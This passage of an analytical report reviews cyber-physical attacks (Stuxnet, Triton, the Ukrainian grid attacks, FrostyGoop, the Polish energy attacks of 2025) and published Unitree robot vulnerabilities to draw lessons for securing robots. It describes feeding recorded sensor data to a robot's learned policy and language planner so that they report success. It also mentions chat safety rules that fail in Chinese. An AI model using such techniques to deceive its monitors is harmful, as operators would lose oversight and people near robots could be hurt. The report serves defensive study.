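Microsoft began in August 2010 to patch the Windows flaws that Stuxnet used, and Verisign revoked the two stolen certificates that had made parts of the code look legitimate. Siemens, which made the controllers, did not patch one flaw in its programming tool until 2012. In 2013, Langner could find no patch for the method Stuxnet used to fake sensor values, which relied on the controllers' normal functions. Cutting the attackers' internet connection did not stop the code on an infected controller, because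 it needed no further instructions.

### How much damage Stuxnet did

The best-known estimate of Stuxnet's damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, based it on reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors regularly visited the plant. In November 2009, Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed. By the February 2010 report, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section. Albright and colleagues infer that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010 because they had broken.

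Centrifuges at Natanz also failed without sabotage, at a rate of up to 10% a year according to officials close to the agency. At that rate, the whole plant would lose a little over 200 in three months. If the 1,000 failures happened between the two inspection reports, they were four or five times the expected number, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Stuxnet may not have caused the centrifuge failures. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-speed equipment that the code looked for, and a bad batch of parts could also explain failures concentrated in one section. They also doubted that the rotors had time to reach the highest speed the code commanded. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that software had created problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges, but he did not name Stuxnet.

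Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear programme is even less certain than the number of broken machines. Langner estimates that it delayed the programme by two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of impact circumstantial and inconclusive and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran. A draft report from Albright's institute, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), said that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. According to figures from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, that stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

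Langner concludes that the attackers wanted to shorten the lives of Iran's centrifuges and make its engineers doubt their own competence. He points out that the valve attack could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but the code monitored the machines closely and seems to have stopped short of that. Sudden destruction would have revealed the sabotage, and it would not have ended the programme, because in 2010 Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges and only 4,000 in operation.

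Langner attributes Stuxnet to the United States because its agencies are responsible for preventing nuclear proliferation and because the *New York Times* published officials' accounts of a secret operation. Press reports also named Israel as a partner.

### Triton and the safety controllers

Triton targeted the plant's safety instrumented system, which handles emergency shutdowns and used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. According to *Triton (2017)*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, the intruders gained remote access to a workstation for the safety system and used it to reprogram the controllers. They disguised their program as part of the manufacturer's software.

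According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which maintains records of attackers' techniques, a fault in the malware then triggered a safety shutdown that stopped the plant. The investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

Control of the safety system let the intruders shut the plant down at will or prevent a shutdown when the plant needed one. Preventing a shutdown is much more dangerous, but it causes no harm until the process becomes unsafe. To cause an explosion or gas release deliberately, the intruders would therefore also have had to attack the ordinary control system. An attack tree would join the two attacks at an AND node.

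Investigators inferred from the choice of target that the attackers wanted physical damage. According to eWeek, the security company FireEye noted that the intruders already had a reliable foothold in the ordinary control system and could have worked towards stopping the plant from there. They went on to the safety system instead. Wylie's *TRISIS Takeaways* (TRISIS is another name for Triton) adds that much simpler commands would have been enough for a shutdown. Wylie thinks the tool was probably meant to accompany an attack on the control system. This reasoning is persuasive, but the intruders might also have been building a capability for later use, and the attack ended before their aim became clear.

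Suspicion fell first on Iran and then on Russia. FireEye concluded with high confidence in *TRITON Attribution* (2018) that a research institute owned by the Russian government had supported the intrusion. In 2022, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute over the attack, but no court has tested them at trial. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the advisory *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* also in 2022.

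The first technical report, Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), found that the malware did not rely on any inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. Schneider later disclosed that the malware had exploited a flaw in older firmware. The main weakness was a path from the plant's other computers to its safety controllers, which patching that flaw would not have removed. Carcano's *TRITON* (2018) notes that safety systems should run on a dedicated, isolated network, but that plants sometimes connect them to the control network to share data, simplify maintenance or save money.

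Triconex controllers also have a physical key that can block reprogramming. Wylie warns that such settings help prevent a first infection but do nothing once an attacker has compromised the safety system.

### What carries over to robots

In the valve attack, the plant's control program responded sensibly to the false readings it received, but it had no effect on the valves. An intruder with control of a robot's main computer could do the same to a learned policy by giving it recorded camera images and joint positions while separate code moved the motors. A language planner that checks whether each step has succeeded, as Google DeepMind's does, would receive the recording and report success. A person watching through the phone app would see the same recording and reach the same conclusion. Training the policy to resist jailbreaks would not help, because the policy would not have failed.

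However, the deception should be harder to sustain on a robot. A plant in steady operation looks much the same from one minute to the next, so 21 seconds of data was enough. In a busy room, a short video loop would show the same person walking past repeatedly, and frozen joint readings would contradict a moving camera image. An intruder would have to generate convincing false data continuously or act when the robot was supposed to be idle. A supervising program could make this harder by ordering a small, unpredictable movement and checking that a separate sensor registered it.

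The separate sensor must be out of the intruder's reach. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes sabotage software, with parts dating from 2005, that altered the results of engineering calculations. Symantec's *Fast16* later identified the targets as simulations of nuclear detonations. The software could also infect other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine might get the same wrong answer. A robot maker would have much the same problem if it ran a second model to check the first on the same computer and under the same administrator account.

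The two attacks at Natanz also allow a rough comparison of sabotage with and without control of the protection system. In the valve attack, the intruders used the protection system to cause the damage. In the speed attack they left it alone, and Langner expects that it would have isolated each broken centrifuge and released the excess pressure. Albright and colleagues likewise suggest that independent safety systems may have saved some machines. The comparison shows how an untouched protection system can limit damage, but not by how much, because nobody has published separate damage figures for the two attacks.

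Triton illustrates the same point about independence more directly. Intruders at the Saudi plant followed the kind of path that the worked tree assumes, from the main computer to the safety controller. Carcano's reasons for connecting safety systems to other networks also apply to robots, since a maker who can update a safety controller remotely saves the cost of sending a technician. The shutdown that exposed Triton suggests an inexpensive precaution, which is for staff to investigate any unexplained safety stop as a possible intrusion before they restart the robot.

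Learning the physical process took a lot of work in both cases. Symantec estimates that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers, and that the developers needed a replica of the plant's control equipment. Langner argues that they must also have tested Stuxnet on a working cascade filled with uranium gas, because an empty centrifuge behaves differently. This knowledge could also go out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, which would have made the valve attack useless.

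The safety controllers that Triton targeted communicated in a proprietary format with no public documentation. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers had probably reverse engineered it. In a later intrusion at another site, according to CERT-EU (2019), the same group was allegedly in the victim's networks for almost a year before it reached the safety system's engineering workstation.

A learned policy could supply much of the process knowledge an attacker would otherwise need. An intruder who wants to move a humanoid's joints directly has to solve balance, among other problems. If the policy accepts the intruder's instructions, a sentence may be enough to use the skills its makers trained into it.

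### Where the analogy fails

Stuxnet had to push centrifuges outside their normal operating range to damage them, but a robot arm can injure a person in its path while moving at a permitted speed. An attacker may therefore need no special knowledge of the machine's limits. A safety controller that checks only speed and force could miss the danger, so it must also check where people are.

Secrecy may matter less to someone attacking a robot than it did to Stuxnet's developers. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding it, because the sabotage had to continue for months. An attacker who wants to injure one person or frighten a company's customers could skip most of that work, but one who wants to watch a household through the robot's cameras would still need to do it.

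Robots are also much easier to study than Natanz was. Natanz was a secret plant, and testing an attack on it meant replicating part of it. Anyone with enough money can buy a commercial robot, take it apart as Mayoral-Vilches did with the Unitree G1, and test attacks on it privately for as long as they like. Triton's target falls in between, because the safety controllers were commercial products but the process they protected was specific to the plant.

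That may be part of why Triton did not spread. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems?* says more than 15,000 sites used the same safety system, but the malware reportedly hit only one. Changes that would be dangerous in one plant might do nothing in another. Robots of the same model share a body, software and often a policy, so an attack that works on a purchased unit is likely to work on many others. However, each robot will have a different room and different people around it.

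Langner anticipated this trade-off for power stations and other standardised plants, where attackers could give up some reliability to gain scale. An attack that succeeds one time in ten is a poor way to sabotage a single enrichment plant, but it would compromise about 1,000 robots in a fleet of 10,000. Defenders of a fleet have one advantage, which is that the maker can send a fix to every robot at once, whereas a fix for industrial plants has to wait until each plant schedules maintenance.

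Langner also argued in 2013 that similar attacks on civilian infrastructure would not require a state's resources. Triton does little to support that view, because investigators again blamed a state institution and the attackers again targeted a carefully chosen plant. The argument is stronger for robots, because an attacker can buy the test equipment and the policy is already trained to move the machine.

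## Power grids and exposed controllers: attacks that used ordinary access

Stuxnet and Triton each required specialist knowledge of one plant's equipment. Other attackers have cut off electricity and heating, opened a dam valve and stopped a turbine mostly by logging in, or by sending commands that the equipment accepts in normal use. A robot's app, cloud account and maintenance login can give the same kind of access to its motors.

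### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* puts the number of substations involved at 30. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the intruders struck the companies within 30 minutes of one another. Several people opened the circuit breakers remotely, using either administration tools already on the companies' computers or the control system's own client software. The intruders had valid logins, obtained "via unknown means" according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an update from ICS-CERT, the US government's control-system response team.

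All three companies also found malware called BlackEnergy on their networks. CISA suspects that it helped the intruders steal logins, but could not establish whether it played any role. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* attributes the disconnection of the substations to malware. CISA's version is better supported because it draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, who said the intruders used the destructive malware at the end of the attack, but the interviewers could not examine the technical evidence. The disagreement matters to defenders because antivirus software might catch a malicious program but would not stop a person with a valid login from opening a breaker.

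Power returned after several hours, according to *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, the law firm Hunton's summary of the industry investigation. Staff had to restore the substations by hand, on site. The intruders had tried to slow them down by wiping computers, corrupting the firmware of devices that linked substations to the network, and scheduling the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. They also flooded a call centre with calls so customers could not report the outage. When the US team published its account, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

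The investigation found that the intruders had begun studying the companies' systems about six months earlier. Opening a breaker took little skill once they were in the right program. Much of the work was learning how each company ran its network.

On 17 December 2016, attackers used a different method to cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Purpose-built software, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, sent the switching commands itself, using the grid equipment's normal protocols. Estimates usually put the outage at about a fifth of the city's electricity demand. Engineers again restored power by manual switching.

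The purpose-built software used in the Kyiv attack caused a shorter outage than people with stolen logins had caused a year earlier. Such software could still allow larger attacks, because a program can repeat the same commands at many substations while a person has to work through them one at a time. MITRE's *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems* (2022) used the Kyiv attack as a test case for developing intrusion detection methods. Detection is difficult when each command is valid on its own, so defenders have to look for an unusual sender, time or sequence.

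### False readings in Lviv

In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in the Ukrainian city of Lviv left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating in sub-zero temperatures. Recovery took almost two days. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) reconstructs the attack for Dragos from details that Ukraine's security service shared.

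The attackers may have entered in April 2023 through an unidentified flaw in an internet-facing router. They copied user credentials in November and December, and in January they sent commands directly to the heating controllers. The company had not adequately separated the router, its management servers and the controllers. The controllers used Modbus, a 1979 protocol that in its basic form does not check who sent a command.

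The attackers installed an older version of the controllers' firmware, which lacked the monitoring functions the company relied on. They then changed parameters so that the controllers reported incorrect measurements, as MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* also records. The heating system acted on those measurements and stopped heating the buildings properly.

In Stuxnet's valve attack, false readings hid damage that commands were causing, while in Lviv the false readings themselves caused the harm. A false distance reading could likewise lead a robot with a sound policy to drive its arm into someone.

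Dragos found FrostyGoop, the malware it connects with the attack, in April 2024. It first thought, with low confidence, that someone had built the malware for testing, but changed its view when it learned of the Lviv outage. FrostyGoop sends Modbus commands and is not specific to one make of controller, so it could affect many kinds of equipment. Graham and colleagues counted more than 46,000 Modbus devices exposed to the internet worldwide, but exposure alone does not show what an attacker could make each one do.

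### Default and weak passwords

Between November 2023 and January 2024, a group using the name CyberAv3ngers broke into at least 75 controllers in the United States, including at least 34 in water and wastewater systems. The controllers, made by the Israeli company Unitronics, were reachable from the internet with a default password or none. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), written with other US agencies and foreign partners, links the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

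The attackers put an anti-Israel message on the controllers' screens, and early coverage focused on this. In December 2023, CISA described the compromise as mainly defacing the display, though it might also stop the controller from working. A year later, the updated advisory added that the attackers had erased the control programs and installed replacements with no inputs or outputs, so the devices could not do their jobs. The attackers had also renamed devices and blocked remote changes to delay repairs. The advisory gives the number of compromised devices but not the number of water systems that lost pumping or treatment.

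On 12 December 2023, Unitronics released a software update that makes users change the default password. The advisory also asks manufacturers not to ship products with default passwords, because any buyer can learn a password that thousands of devices share.

A weak password probably also let attackers open a dam valve at Lake Risevatnet in western Norway. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) attributes the entry to a poorly protected control panel on the web, citing preliminary findings. ArcticToday's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* gives the flow as 500 litres a second for four hours, which comes to about 7.2 million litres. The river could carry the extra water, and nobody was hurt.

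The same login at a different dam might have caused a flood, so the harm done is a poor measure of how serious the access was. This also applies to a robot arm, where the harm depends on whether anyone is in its path.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large heat and power plant in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

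Every affected farm had an internet-facing device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. It accepted logins without a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The attackers erased too many logs for investigators to establish how they first got in, but some gateways had known flaws in the past, and companies in the industry often reuse passwords between sites. Once inside, the attackers used default logins on the control equipment. They loaded corrupted firmware onto one type of controller, making it restart endlessly, and deleted the files on another.

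Grid operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation as well. Even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid at the time.

Some of the controllers could check a digital signature before installing new firmware, but no owner had turned this feature on. CERT Polska also notes that a flaw, which the manufacturer fixed in a later version, could have let attackers bypass the check. A robot maker could avoid the first problem by making signature checks compulsory from the start.

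At two farms, the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. These relays serve some of the same functions as a robot's safety controller. The attackers got in through a built-in account with a default password. The manufacturer's recommended installation would have disabled that account automatically. Disabling the relays required only this login, whereas Triton's developers had to reverse engineer a safety system to reprogram it.

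The large plant fared better. Intruders had spent months collecting information there and had obtained privileged accounts, which they used to spread a program that destroys data. Security software detected the program altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 computers. The attackers tried a slightly modified version the same day, which also failed.

### From a wind farm to a turbine

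The physical disruption happened at a smaller plant that heated the homes of about 50,000 people. Its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped around 7 a.m. the same day. Maintenance was under way, so staff blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how investigators spent more than three months tracing the stoppage back to a wind farm.

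The attackers had gone from the wind farm's gateway to its mobile router, which connected to a private mobile network run by the grid operator. A configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heat plant that still had its default administrator login. It connected the mobile network to the plant's control equipment, giving the attackers a way around the plant's firewall. Once inside, they also tried and failed to log in to the firewall.

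They spent about a week exploring the plant's network and connected to three turbine and process controllers on Christmas Day. Four days later, according to plant staff, they put the controllers into stop mode and locked them with new passwords. About half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, operators began resetting the controllers and loading backups. Customers did not lose heat. Resetting the controllers was the fastest way to restart the plant, but it also erased their logs, which held some of the evidence of why the plant had stopped.

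CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that entered a control network through a private mobile network. It recommends treating such networks as untrusted and preventing connected devices from contacting each other. A company whose robots share a private mobile network should check whether its systems trust that network and whether the robots can connect to one another. If they can, an attacker who compromises the least secure robot, perhaps a forgotten demonstration model, could use it to reach the rest.

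### Access, skill and harm

In all seven cases where attackers interfered with control equipment, they gained physical control through the software layer. The table leaves out the large Polish heat plant, where the destructive program reached office computers and servers but not the machinery. The skill ratings are rough judgements based on the published accounts.

| Case | First access | How attackers gained control | Skill needed | Harm |
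|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Valid logins from an unknown source | Remote access to the companies' control software | Moderate; long preparation | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Unclear | Purpose-built software sending normal grid commands | High | Part of the city without power for about an hour |
| Unitronics, 2023–24 | Default password or none | Replacement control programs | Low to moderate | At least 75 controllers compromised; effect on water service unclear |
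| Lviv, 2024 | Possibly a router flaw | Commands that changed controllers' readings | Moderate to high | Over 600 buildings affected for almost two days |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Probably a weak password | The valve's web panel | Low | Four hours of extra flow; no injuries |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote access without a second factor | Default logins on control equipment | Moderate | Loss of remote control; generation continued |
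| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | A wind farm's gateway | A default login, then stop commands to other controllers | Moderate to high | Turbine stopped briefly; no loss of heating |

On the public evidence, none of the seven attacks needed a flaw specific to the controller to gain physical control. A login was enough in four of them (Ukraine in 2015, Unitronics, the Norwegian dam and the Polish farms). In Kyiv and Lviv, the equipment accepted commands in a protocol it normally used. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant used both a login and normal protocol commands, although missing logs leave some doubt about how they locked its controllers. The Kyiv malware included a tool for exploiting a flaw in protection relays, but the outage did not depend on it.

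Adding Stuxnet and Triton, which both exploited flaws in the control systems' software, would make the share two in nine. Neither figure is a reliable rate, because these are well-known cases and not a random sample. The share also depends on what counts as a flaw. Logging in with the default Unitronics password can be classed as ordinary access, but that password has its own entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so an analyst counting catalogue entries would classify the attack as exploiting a flaw.

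Flaws in the network equipment around the controllers may have mattered more. The Lviv attackers possibly exploited a flaw in a router, and some of the Polish gateways had been vulnerable for long periods. A robot's owner therefore needs to patch the office router as well as the robot.

Even capable intruders had gaps in their knowledge of the processes they attacked. At the Polish farms, the attackers seem to have used partly automated tools that worked through devices in address order and stopped attacking a network segment when one attack failed. At the smaller heat plant, they failed to reach some of the motor drives, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete. CERT Polska also thinks that a language model wrote much of the data-destroying script used against the manufacturing company. The part that overwrote files was apparently meant to save time, but it was slower than overwriting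 each file completely.

In the worked attack tree, attacks like these belong to branch C, the takeover of the robot's computer. A better-trained policy would not prevent them. The cases support giving that branch a low attacker cost, because most of them included at least one step that required only a password. They cannot be used to estimate the branch's probability, because nobody knows how many intruders tried similar logins and failed, or how many succeeded and did nothing.

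Manual recovery limited the damage in Ukraine, and backups of the controllers' programs helped shorten the outage at the smaller Polish heat plant. CISA advises operators to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". For a robot, such a plan requires a stop button that works without the main computer and a way to reinstall trusted software without the network connection that an attacker may control.

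### Why incident counts disagree

The number of cyberattacks with physical effects depends on what counts as one attack and what counts as a physical effect. The 2015 Ukrainian outage was one coordinated operation against three companies and, according to Dragos, 30 substations. The Unitronics break-ins could count as one campaign, four waves or at least 75 devices. Counting only attacks that changed the physical process would exclude the Polish farms, where generation continued, but include the smaller heat plant. If damage to control equipment were enough, the farms would add at least 30 sites to the total.

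Dragos lists FrostyGoop as the ninth piece of malware made specifically for industrial control systems. This frequently cited tally counts tools rather than attacks or harm. It excludes cases where someone opens a dam valve with a password or stops a turbine through a default login, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary access causes physical effects.

Dragos also sells monitoring for industrial networks, and Graham and colleagues recommend such monitoring in the same document that announces FrostyGoop. A vendor has a commercial reason to emphasise threats that its products detect, and it mainly sees its customers' networks and the malware samples it collects. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and much less would be known about the Lviv attack without the company's work.

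Many incidents never reach a public list. The smaller Polish plant had reported a malfunction, and CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks that day. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* adds that investigators could reconstruct the attack route only because one router ran older software that kept its logs through a factory reset. Without the other attacks and those logs, the incident would probably still be blamed on a contractor's error.

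The public first learned of that attack on 8 August 2026, more than seven months after the turbine stopped, when CERT Polska released its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Any count of attacks in 2026 will therefore be incomplete for some time. The Record contrasts CERT Polska's advice to report unexplained failures with the narrower duties under the European Union's cybersecurity law. An attack on a robot could also go unreported, because an owner who sees the robot drop a load or move unexpectedly may assume it has a bug and restart it.

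Attackers can also inflate attack counts with false claims. CyberAv3ngers has claimed several break-ins at Israeli organisations that did not happen, and most claims by a related group, Soldiers of Solomon, also proved false. The counts may also miss intruders who quietly keep access to a plant, since they are harder to count than groups that seek publicity.

It is less certain who carried out the Polish attacks than what physically happened. CERT Polska linked the servers and routers used in the attacks to a group known as Static Tundra, which analysts associate with Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos had linked the attacks to a different group with moderate confidence. CERT Polska saw some resemblance between the data-destroying program and tools used by Sandworm, another Russian group, but considered it too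 weak to show who wrote the program. In July 2026, the UK government and EU member states jointly attributed the attack on Poland's grid to the FSB's Centre 16 (*UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*). The follow-up analysis of the smaller heat plant does not identify an attacker.

The British announcement also said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, which goes further than CERT Polska's published findings. CERT Polska reported that the larger plant supplied heat to almost 500,000 customers and that losing all the farms would not have destabilised the grid.

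Norway's security service blamed Russian hackers for opening the dam valve, and the Russian embassy in Oslo called such accusations "unfounded and politically motivated", according to The Star's *Norway's security service sees stepped-up Russian espionage in Arctic* (2026). Defenders can act on these cases without settling who was responsible, because changing a default password stops any attacker from using it, although a state agency is more likely than a teenager to have another way in.

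## Takeover of robot dogs, humanoids and factory arms

Shared passwords and commands that need no login have helped intruders get into power grids and heating plants, and researchers have found similar weaknesses in commercial robots. Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1 humanoid, has the longest public record of such weaknesses. Most of the evidence comes from researchers breaking into robots they owned, so it shows what an attacker could do but not how often attacks happen.

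Unitree features prominently in this research partly because of its prices. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, who took apart the G1, explains that researchers concentrate on the company because its robots are available and affordable. Another maker may have fewer published flaws only because few researchers can buy its robots.

### The remote-access service in the Go1

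In March 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that the Go1, a four-legged consumer robot, started a remote-access service every time it was switched on. The service opened a tunnel, a connection that gets through the firewall of a home or office network. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, notes that the robot's documentation did not mention the service and that owners had no say in whether it ran. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

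An attacker could use the tunnel from anywhere on the internet but needed a management key. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), anyone who found a public web interface could see where Go1s were and watch live video from those online, without logging in. If the owner had not changed the factory password on the onboard computer, the attacker could also take full control. An intruder could then use the tunnel to go from the robot to other computers on the surrounding network.

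Makris and Finisterre confirmed the flaw on each other's robots. They also found that Go1s at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point. The management key worked for the whole service, so an attacker did not need the robots to infect one another.

The flaw's severity depended on who had that key. AHA! tentatively scored it 6.1 out of 10 (medium), assuming an attacker would first need privileged access. Axios called it critical. By then at least two outsiders had the key, which makes the 6.1 seem too low.

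heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* also reports that a researcher had publicly raised the suspicion in December 2023. Unitree withdrew the key only after the full disclosure more than a year later. The company said in a statement published by TechBullion that it had changed the key on 24 March 2025 and closed the service on 29 March. AHA! had advised owners to remove the service from their robots anyway, because a new key would restore access through it.

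Unitree said that hackers had obtained the key illegally, that the service existed to demonstrate remote control to customers, and that the Go1 was offline by default. Being offline by default is compatible with AHA!'s account, since a service that starts automatically still needs an internet connection. The published evidence does not show whether Unitree meant to build a surveillance tool. Makris could not tell whether it was deliberate or "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming", while John Moolenaar, who chaired the US House committee on China, called it intentional.

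### UniPwn, September 2025

Unitree said its newer robots were unaffected by the Go1 flaw. On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published a different flaw, which they named UniPwn, that affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker needed only to be within Bluetooth range to exploit it.

Owners use Bluetooth to give a new robot its Wi-Fi settings. The robots encrypted these messages, but every unit used the same keys, which Makris had published in July. Anyone with the keys could also pass the robot's identity check, because the correct answer never changed. The robot then ran part of the Wi-Fi settings as a command, a flaw called command injection. The command ran as root, the account with unlimited rights over the operating system.

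One flaw affected four Unitree models because they shared firmware. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, all Unitree models use firmware from one codebase, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2. Reusing code saves a robot maker a lot of work, but it also lets an attacker learn about an expensive humanoid by studying a cheap robot dog.

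Makris and Finisterre described the flaw as wormable, meaning that an infected robot could find and infect others in range on its own. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot, but Makris said an attacker could do much more, such as install a program that sent data out and blocked new firmware. In that case, a later fix from Unitree would not reach the infected robots.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-35027* notes that the official database entry does not link to a Unitree advisory, so owners cannot tell from it which firmware version is safe.

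Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to disable Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. However, the firmware may not let owners disable Bluetooth, and a robot cut off from the internet may miss updates. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he told IEEE Spectrum. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris said the force had ignored the researchers' attempts to warn it.

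### The firmware-encryption weakness

The next disclosure, CVE-2026-1442, concerned the updates themselves. According to NVD (2026), an attacker could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's update encryption, alter an update, and produce a file that the robot would accept as genuine. The weakness appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. Encryption can keep an update's contents secret, but a robot must also check who made the update. A digital signature makes this possible, provided that only the maker has the signing key.

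An altered update is harmless until someone installs it, and at the time of disclosure there was no publicly documented way to get one onto a robot without the owner's knowledge. In an attack tree, forging the update and delivering it would sit under an AND node, since an attacker needs both. The disclosure covered only forging.

Someone who sells used robots could carry out the second step by installing the altered firmware before the sale. An intruder with root access can already change the software, so has less need of altered firmware, but might use it to keep control after the owner reinstalls. NVD lists no fix. Robots already in use would probably have to receive any fix through the flawed update system.

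### The G1 EDU, August 2026

On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to gain root access, on Unitree's G1 EDU, a separate model from the standard G1. Both reach the computer that controls the robot's walking. The official entries for these flaws cover firmware up to version 1.5.2, and it is still unconfirmed whether other Unitree robots have them.

The first starts on the robot's network. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a chain of three weaknesses: a bridge to the middleware that required no login, a fixed key that any program on the robot could read, and an upload function that could write files outside its proper folder. The upload function belonged to the robot's chat software, so a feature added for conversation gave attackers another way into the software layer without their having to mislead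 the language model.

The attack using the second flaw, CVE-2026-76640, starts within Bluetooth range. The robot accepted the first set-up messages without pairing, but later steps required a key. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that Unitree's cloud service gave this key to anyone with a valid account, without checking that the robot belonged to that account. With the key, Laflamme reached the Wi-Fi set-up program and gained root access through a buffer overflow, by sending the program more data than it had reserved space for.

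INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as needing no credentials. The Bluetooth connection needed none, but Laflamme's full route required a Unitree account, which didn't have to be the owner's. The route also suggests that Unitree had improved the set-up process that UniPwn exploited. UniPwn relied on keys shared by every robot, whereas Laflamme recovered a key for a particular robot. The weak point was now the server that supplied that key.

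Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before the disclosure. This blocked Laflamme's exact route at once and required no action from owners, but the buffer overflow remained on the robots. An attacker with an account linked to the robot, or with a key collected earlier, could still exploit it.

It is less clear whether the firmware is fixed. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any version was safe. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) cites Laflamme as saying that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. That version reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked it himself. HOL's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* (2026), a vulnerability listing last checked on 11 October, still recorded no fix. Owners should install the newer version, but none of these sources confirms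 that it fixes the flaw.

In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON security conference, launched a database containing 255 records specific to robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127, about half, compared with 90% for AI software. The true share for robots could be higher, because makers may release fixes that the databases never record.

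Unitree responded much better than it had a year earlier. Laflamme praised its security team for replying quickly, and he earned $6,700 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws.

### Ten weaknesses in the Go2

These disclosures each follow one or two routes into a robot. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, looked for weaknesses across the whole Go2 system, including its phone app, cloud service and hardware. They inspected the app's code, intercepted its traffic, replayed and forged messages, and probed the robot's ports. They reported ten weaknesses:

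| Weakness | Starting access | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| One encryption key for all robots | Bluetooth range | Software |
| Predictable greeting during set-up | Bluetooth range | Software |
| Wi-Fi password open to interception | Bluetooth range | Software |
| App that accepts any server's certificate | A position between the phone and the cloud | Software |
| Factory password for remote login | Same network | Software |
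| Chat safety rules that fail in Chinese | Conversation with the robot | Model |
| App that relays commands from other apps | A malicious app on the owner's phone | Software |
| Weak check on who claims a robot | Bluetooth range | Software |
| Weak check on who removes an owner | A compromised app or a recorded request | Software |
| Unprotected access to firmware | A cable connected to the robot | Hardware |

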